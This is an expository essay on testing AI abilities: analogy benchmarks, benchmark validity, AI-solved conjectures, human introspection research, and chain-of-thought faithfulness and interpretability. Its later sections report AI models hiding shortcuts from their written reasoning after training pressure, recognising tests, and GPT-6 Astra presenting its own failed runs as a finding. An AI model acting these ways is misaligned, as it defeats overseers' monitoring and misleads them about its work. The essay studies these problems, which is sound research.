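Here is a new problem of the same type. If *t n j r* changes to *t n j q*, what should *k w b f* change to?

| What the solver does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Takes the next letter in the new alphabet | *k w b z* |
| Takes the next letter in the ordinary alphabet | *k w b g* |
| Copies the letter that changed | *k w b q* |
| Goes one letter too far in the new alphabet | *k w b t* |

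Only the first answer is correct. The other three would all score zero, even though the fourth solver may have understood the rule and only miscounted.

GPT-3 did worse with the new alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell then ran a larger test, in which they moved between 2 and 20 letters or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' scores fell sharply on the altered ones. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. The models could usually name the next or previous letter in a new alphabet, so they had understood the instruction. When the problems also required another step, such as carrying a rule over from letters to numbers, people got only 35.8% right and GPT-4 27.1%.

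The same models handled some changes well. In puzzles that require completing a grid of digits, GPT-4 did as well when Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols. But when they moved the blank square from the bottom right corner to a random place, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's scores didn't fall. A model can be robust to one change and not another, so testers need to say which changes they tried.

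Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that problems with a rearranged alphabet require counting positions in a list, which language models did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up the letters' positions and did about as well as people. Nearly half of its mistakes followed a different but valid rule, a rate similar to people's. For instance, if *x k l y w* changes to *x y l k w*, the intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters also fits.

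Hodel and West had published their problems before this version of GPT-4 finished training, so the problems could have been in its training data. To check for this, Webb and colleagues also repeated the test with an alphabet that nobody had used before, and the results were nearly identical.

However, their comparison changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. GPT-4 had to give only the answer when it worked without code, but with code it could also work through the problem in writing first, which by itself often helps. Lewis and Mitchell's check on the next and previous letters also makes counting a weaker explanation for errors on single-step problems. Still, the reply is good evidence that the earlier tests underestimated GPT-4, whether because it lacked a way to count or because it couldn't work through the problems in writing.

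Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave 1,200 problems with a rearranged alphabet to GPT-5.4 and four Chinese models. Half of the problems involved steps of one letter and half involved steps of two. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4 with newer models.

| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
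| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In an earlier study, people solved 51.5% of the problems with steps of two. GPT-5.4 doesn't need the usual alphabet, so the old criticism that GPT-3 and GPT-4 relied on it doesn't apply. GLM-5.3 still loses half its score when the steps get longer.

Long and colleagues used a single alphabet and a set of problems that Webb and colleagues had put online, so the models may have seen them in training. Testing the models with a new random alphabet would be an easy way to check. Long and colleagues also accepted only one answer to each problem. Several models did worst at repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. On the version with steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7%. In the 2024 test, all ten mistakes GPT-4 made on this task with code followed a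 valid alternative rule. Some of the newer models' mistakes may also follow valid rules, but checking this would require reading their answers.

### Two models with the same score

Even a perfect score on analogy problems with many new alphabets wouldn't show that a model is good at analogies in law or medicine. Whether the problems measure a general ability to draw analogies is a question of construct validity, which is as hard to establish for AI systems as for animals.

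Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. All six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task.

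*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round and explains the scoring. The tasks include planning research projects and designing graphics, and the score is the percentage of Epoch's requirements for an employee's work that the model's work meets. A score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would send the work back. In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their text too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which is an example of auxiliary oversight.

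Two models that tied on the index scored differently on the work tasks, so the index evidently misses something that matters at Epoch. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores can differ from performance at work: people who write benchmarks prefer tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks, and real work requires a model to gather context and use judgement.

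A single number can also hide differences between benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two slightly older models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index and scored a record 170 in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. An employer who needed a programmer and looked only at the overall number would have chosen the wrong model.

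However, one pair of models is weak evidence about the index as a whole, and Epoch's tasks reflect one organisation's work and taste. Epoch also removed a task that involved making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough, and a test that drops the tasks models have mastered will understate their progress. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 professional tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. The two results needn't conflict, because "professional work" is probably not one ability, and the best way to predict how well a model will do a particular job is to test it on a sample of that job.

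### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

A language model's training data may include the original study behind a behavioural test, along with its criticisms, controls and expected answers. Chimpanzees cannot read about the experiments used on them, so laboratories can use a new control for decades after it is published. A published control for language models may become less useful much sooner, because the next generation of models may learn it in training.

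A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. Animals notice when they are in a laboratory, but they don't know what the experimenters hope to find, whereas a model has read enough exams and research papers to make a good guess. It could then behave differently from how it would with an ordinary user, and its score would be a misleading guide to its behaviour outside tests. Testers can make their questions resemble ordinary requests, but it is hard to know whether the model still recognises the test.

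In other ways, AI systems are much easier to study. An experimenter can start a fresh copy of a model for every question, so it has no practice from earlier tests, unlike the rooks that had already learned to drop stones. The experimenter can also ask the same question a hundred times, as in the study of letter counting. Burnell and colleagues recommend such repetition because a model's answers vary, sometimes greatly on complex tasks. But a hundred trials with copies of one model, like a hundred trials with one animal, provide little evidence about others.

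Developers also attach tools to models, such as the code that GPT-4 used to look up letters. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use. They accept the odd consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when somebody gives it a calculator.

Researchers can look inside many models while they solve a problem, and change what they find there. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model two letter-string prompts that began with the same letters but followed different rules. One rule changed the last letter to the next in the alphabet, and the other changed the first letter to the one before. The researchers then copied part of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how far the answer shifted towards the other rule.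 A shift shows that the copied activity helps produce the answer. Researchers can disrupt a region of a monkey's brain with magnetic pulses, but they cannot copy a precise pattern of activity from one of its thoughts into another. Millière and Rathkopf warn that a pattern inside a network can look meaningful but contribute little to what the network does.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Doubts about benchmarks mostly concern questions with known answers. Mitchell quotes researchers who argue that a model could solve every problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, without reasoning like an expert mathematician. That caution was reasonable for contest problems, which resemble many earlier ones, but in 2026 AI systems solved problems that experts had been unable to solve.

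In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to many problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the release included a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. In November, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes. Sophie Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026) that this disproof also passed Lean's checks.

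These results exclude most of the explanations that make benchmark scores hard to interpret. No training data contained the answers, because nobody knew them. A proof checker accepts only valid steps, so a model can't pass by guessing or by imitating the style of a correct answer. Approximate retrieval is harder to exclude, since every proof builds on earlier ones, but Moshkovitz's remark counts against it. If combining known ideas in a new way to settle a famous question is only retrieval, then much of human mathematics is retrieval too. If the models work quite differently from mathematicians, counting that against them would be mechanistic chauvinism.

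The breadth of the results also matters. A system built to search for one kind of object might settle one conjecture and be unable to do anything else. Success on unrelated problems is hard to explain without a fairly general mathematical ability, just as it would be hard to explain a dozen unrelated kinds of helping by a chimpanzee's liking for rustling paper.

A result may still reflect human help as well as the AI system's own ability. In December, Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. According to *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026), a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The proof is strong evidence of what the agents and Pagano can do together, but weaker evidence of what the agents could have done alone. Companies also have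 more reason to announce their models' successes than their failures, so the announcements show what the models can do but not how reliably they do it.

Ability in mathematics also does not guarantee ability elsewhere. A mathematician can find out for certain whether a proof works, but no program can check whether a chart is clear or a research plan is worthwhile. Epoch would still send back the best models' charts and research plans.

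## Would a stated reason settle the question?

Unlike a chimpanzee, a language model can answer in clear sentences when asked why it drew a muddled chart. But the answer is useful evidence only if the model has some way of knowing its own reasons. Psychologists have studied this problem longest in people, whose explanations we usually believe.

### What people say moved them

In a study described in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but almost four times as many shoppers chose the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

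They also discuss a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to fix a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against a cord so that it swayed. Many then solved the problem within a minute, but fewer than a third of them mentioned the swaying cord when he asked how they had thought of the solution.

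According to Nisbett and Wilson, people may be unaware of the thing that influenced them, of their own response, or of the connection between the two. Pfungst's questioners were unaware of their own response, since they didn't know their heads were moving. The shoppers could see which pair was on the right, but missed the connection between its position and their choice.

Nisbett and Wilson think that when people are asked why they did something, they mostly look for a plausible cause, much as they would if they were explaining somebody else's behaviour. When outsiders guessed how the events in such experiments would affect a person, their guesses resembled the participants' own reports. In Hampton's terms, the participants were relying on public information. Such a report can still be true. Someone who says she jumped because of a loud bang is probably right, but a bystander would have given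 the same explanation.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the evidence fitted "the most pessimistic view" of people's ability to report on their thinking. Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990) contrasts this with the position of Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who thought that what people say can be good data if researchers ask for the right thing. A woman multiplying 24 by 6 in her head can say "carry the two" because she is attending to that step. Researchers can check her report against her answer, since carrying three should give her 154 instead of 144. But if they ask her afterwards why she finds multiplication easier than division, she has to work out an answer, and she may have little to go on except what people generally say about arithmetic.

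Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do, so the two sides disagreed less than the pessimistic conclusion suggests. Reports of current thoughts are fairly good evidence, much better than reports of causes. This matters for the comparison with animals because a monkey that declines a memory test indicates the present state of its memory, the kind of thing people report best. Its choice doesn't explain why it has forgotten, which would be the less reliable kind of report.

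### Reasons for a choice one did not make

The stocking study doesn't show that any particular shopper was wrong about position. A quarter of the shoppers would have picked the pair on the right even if position had no effect, so one who picked it and denied that position mattered may have been correct. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) write that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. Their own experiments fill part of this gap because they can show, on a single trial, that someone's explanation is wrong.

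In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. *The reason I chose that one is* (Hall and Johansson, 2011) reports that participants missed the swap on 75% of these trials and went on to explain a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, although only the woman he had not chosen was wearing any. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*.

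According to the British Psychological Society, Johansson said that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to say so. Johansson's group later repeated the trick with jam and tea. Tasters noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

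The man with the earrings can't have been reporting the real reason for his choice. It is less clear what this implies about ordinary trials, in which people explained a choice they had really made. The researchers found no difference between the two sets of explanations in emotion, detail or confidence. If people remembered their reasons on ordinary trials and invented them only after a swap, we might expect the remembered reasons to be more detailed or more confident. The lack of a difference suggests that people often construct their reasons in both cases. But some people may invent reasons as fluently as they remember them, and then the two sets would look alike even if the explanations from ordinary trials were accurate.

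The result may also depend on how carefully people attend to their choices. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues had an interviewer help participants recall in detail how they had chosen, before asking for their reasons. These participants noticed about 80% of the swaps. So people may have more access to their own choices than they normally use, though the interview may just have made them look harder at the photograph.

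### The right answer by an unexpected rule

Language models are especially subject to Nisbett and Wilson's worry because they are so good at producing plausible explanations. They were trained on a vast number of human explanations and could give the usual one for almost any answer, however they had reached it. They could perhaps do this even without the practical grasp that Ryle and Brandom thought a stated rule presupposes.

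A stated rule can still reveal something the answer alone doesn't. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AI models using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The models had to produce the changed grid and state the rule. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers had intended.

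One puzzle shows several coloured objects, and the top and bottom ones disappear. The solvers described the change like this:

| Solver | Stated rule, in brief | The researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two | Fits the examples, but unintended |
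| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Doesn't fit all the examples |

Gemini's rule refers to numbers because the models received each grid as rows of digits, one for each colour. The designers assigned the digits arbitrarily, but the digits happened to fit a pattern in the examples, much as Hans's questioners happened to move when he reached the right number.

These models date from 2025, and all three companies have released much stronger ones since. The following results are for grids in the form of digits, when the models could also write and run code:

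| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People, who saw pictures | 73% | about 7% |

OpenAI's o3 slightly outscored people, but at most 73% of its correct answers came with the intended rule. The figure for people is less certain than it looks, because the researchers could not classify another 19% or so of the human rules, which were missing or unclear. That leaves 74% of people's correct answers with a rule that was definitely the intended one, or 91% of those with a rule that the researchers could classify:

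$$\frac{100-19-7}{100-19}=\frac{74}{81}\approx 0.91$$

If every unclear human rule had been a shortcut, people would have been no better than o3. It is unlikely that all of them were, since people often write unclearly about things they understand. The wording of the rules also points to a real difference, since people more often wrote about objects, shapes and lines, while the models more often wrote about cells, rows and numbers. But people saw pictures and the models saw digits, which would encourage this difference in wording. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given the digits would use the same shortcuts.

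When the models saw pictures instead of digits, their scores fell sharply, but they stated the intended rule more often than they produced a correct grid (23.5% versus 5.8% of the puzzles for Gemini, and 40.0% versus 29.2% for o3). They often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. A tester who looked only at the grids would have concluded that the models had missed the concept. The stated rules therefore helped to correct over-attribution when the models read digits and under-attribution when they saw pictures.

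### Why a matching rule may not be the cause

All this assumes that a model's stated rule had something to do with its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid, right or wrong, matched what the stated rule would produce. It did in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the format. They take this as evidence, though not as a guarantee, that the rules are a reasonable guide to how the models solved the puzzles.

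A match between the stated rule and the grid is weakest as evidence when the grid is correct, because any rule that gives the correct grid will match it. Suppose a model found the middle colour in a row by looking for the middle, but wrote that it had chosen the second smallest of the rarest numbers. If both methods give the same colour, checking the stated rule against the grid won't show that the model didn't use that rule. A match with a wrong grid is stronger evidence. If a model removes the two smallest shapes instead of the top and bottom ones, and states a rule about size, it would be a strange coincidence if size had nothing to do with the answer.

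Even if the model states a rule that matches its grid, it may have chosen the grid first and then found a rule to fit it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule and the grid match 97% of the time when the rule produces the grid, and 93% of the time when the model writes the rule afterwards. The likelihood ratio of a match is 0.97/0.93, or about 1.04, so a match is very weak evidence that the rule produced the grid. People's explanations in the choice-blindness experiment also matched the photographs they were holding, although they had not chosen those photographs.

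The models wrote the rule before the grid, but this doesn't show that they chose the rule first, because they had already reasoned at length and could have chosen the grid then. One could test this by replacing a model's stated rule with a different one that also fits the examples, then letting the model continue. If the new grid follows the replacement, the written rule can guide the answer. If the grid stays the same, the rule was probably only a description.

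A stated rule may also be true of one attempt and not the next. Beger and colleagues ran the models three times on 48 of the puzzles. The overall scores hardly changed, but a model's rules fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles. A model may therefore have no single rule that it uses for a given puzzle.

### Does the reasoning mention the hint?

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated reason matches the process that produced the answer. Researchers can measure part of it by introducing a cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers A. They then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the *written reasoning*, the text that the model produces before its answer, mentions it.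 The score is

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that mention the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

This is Maier's experiment with the cords in a form that researchers can repeat thousands of times. Unlike Maier, they can also give a fresh copy of the subject the same question without the hint, which helps them correct for chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that 240 answers switch to the hinted option and 60 of those mention the hint, a score of 25%. If 40 answers switch to the same option when the researchers merely repeat the question, the hint caused only about 200 of the switches. The score should then be nearer 30%, if all 60 mentions are among those 200.

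*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., Anthropic, 2025) ran this kind of test with six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

A low score doesn't mean that the rest of the reasoning is false. The hint may lead a model to reconsider an option it had rejected, and the argument it then writes may be the actual basis for its choice. Such reasoning is incomplete, like that of a student who works through a problem properly after glimpsing a neighbour's answer. Or the model may have adopted the hinted answer at once and written an argument to fit. The test counts both cases as failures. It can also pass a model that mentions the professor but leaves out something that mattered more.

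Hints like these are also simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. On harder problems, a model often works out part of the answer in the text it writes, as models did when they counted letters. Researchers can test how much an answer depends on the text by cutting the text off partway or inserting a mistake. If the answer changes, the model was using what it had written. An unchanged answer means the model either had it already or could recover it another way. But a model can depend on the text without using it in the way a reader would understand it, so this test alone can't establish faithfulness.

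*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from many organisations, calls written reasoning an imperfect but promising source of evidence about what AI systems intend to do. It also warns that this source may be fragile, because developers' training decisions could make the text less informative.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

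*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's safety report. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. If those features fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the wording of the reasoning would have thought the model was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was taking more.

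In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the change. The penalised run was small and wasn't used in any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The direction of the change is easy to believe, though, because penalising what a model writes tends to change what it writes, whether or not it also changes what the model does. Google doesn't normally penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and gave this run as an example of why.

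Newer models also write less of their thinking down. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Anthropic found the same when it compared Claude Mythos 5.2 with earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these studies used the 2025 hint test, so we can't infer from them whether a current model would mention the professor more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. But when a model can solve a problem without writing anything, the text it does write is a less reliable guide to how it got the answer.

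### Checking a report from the inside

Researchers can measure and change the activity inside many models, so they don't have to take a stated reason on trust. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented the word "rabbit", which suggested that it had planned its rhyme. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, which showed that the plan affected what it wrote.

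The same research found that the model gave a false account of its own arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, it used two parallel processes, one that estimated the approximate size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit exactly. But when asked how it had got 95, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one. As Nisbett and Wilson would expect of a person, it gave the usual explanation for such an answer, which it had presumably learned from the way people describe their sums.

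In October 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* published some evidence that models can sometimes report on their own internal activity, rather than guess at it from what they have read. The experimenters recorded a model's internal activity associated with a particular concept, such as text in capital letters. They then added this activity to the model's processing during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

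As in the hint test, the experimenters knew the right answer because they had planted it. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the planted concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an unusual thought when the experimenters had planted nothing. It sometimes reported an unusual thought before it had written anything related to the concept, so in those cases it can't have detected the concept by reading its own text.

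Another experiment resembled choice blindness. The experimenters put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when they also added the activity for that word to the model's earlier processing, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. So the model seemed to check its earlier activity, which most of the people given the wrong photograph failed to do. But it could not tell that the experimenters had altered that activity.

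Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders also has a counterpart for models. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers to questions, and trained other models to make the same predictions from records of those answers. Llama 3 predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while the stronger GPT-4o, trained on Llama's answers, was correct 31.8% of the time. If Llama had used only public information, GPT-4o should have done about as well, so the result suggests that Llama had some private access to how it would respond. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks. Predicting one's own answer is also different from knowing what caused it, just as a person can predict that they will order the same dish again without being able to say why they like it.

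These results make it hard to claim that models have no access at all to their own states. But a 20% success rate is much too low to accept a model's account of its reasons without checking it, and a model that detects added concepts well could still explain its ordinary decisions poorly.

Another approach is to translate the internal activity into words without relying on the model's own account. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the model. The first turns a pattern of activity, which is a long list of numbers *a*, into a written description. The second has only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers, producing *â*. Training both copies together reduces the error

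$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2$$

A description that says nothing about the activity would be useless to the second copy, so the descriptions tend to become more informative. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model thought it was being tested but didn't say so. This is useful for anyone who wants to know whether a model behaves the same way outside tests.

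However, the training rewards a description for helping the second copy, even if some of it is false. Suppose a model is reading a letter from a French nurse. The description "a letter from a French doctor" might allow a fairly good reconstruction, because the two patterns of activity are probably similar, but it would mislead a reader. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the network being read, and recommends independent checks even for recurring themes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings in other ways, such as by varying the prompt, but they had no equivalent of the healthy volunteers who help doctors interpret a patient's brain scan.

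Interventions avoid some of this difficulty. To test whether o3 removed shapes by size, a researcher with access to its internal activity could look for a pattern that represents size, suppress it and see whether the grid changes. A change would show that the pattern contributed to the answer, provided the researcher could also show that suppressing it hadn't disrupted the model's reasoning in general. If nothing changed, the pattern might be irrelevant, or another part of the network might have done the same job.

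Finding the right pattern is difficult. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe improvements to a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through a computation. The earlier version averaged over many positions in the text, some of them noisy enough to corrupt the result. The new version finds intermediate reasoning steps more reliably, but a tool that still needs such repairs can miss a step that occurred.

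Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. This has proved difficult, and in December 2026 the team announced that it now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. When a model's stated reason and its internal activity seem to disagree, researchers still have to find out whether the model misreported its reason or they misread the activity.
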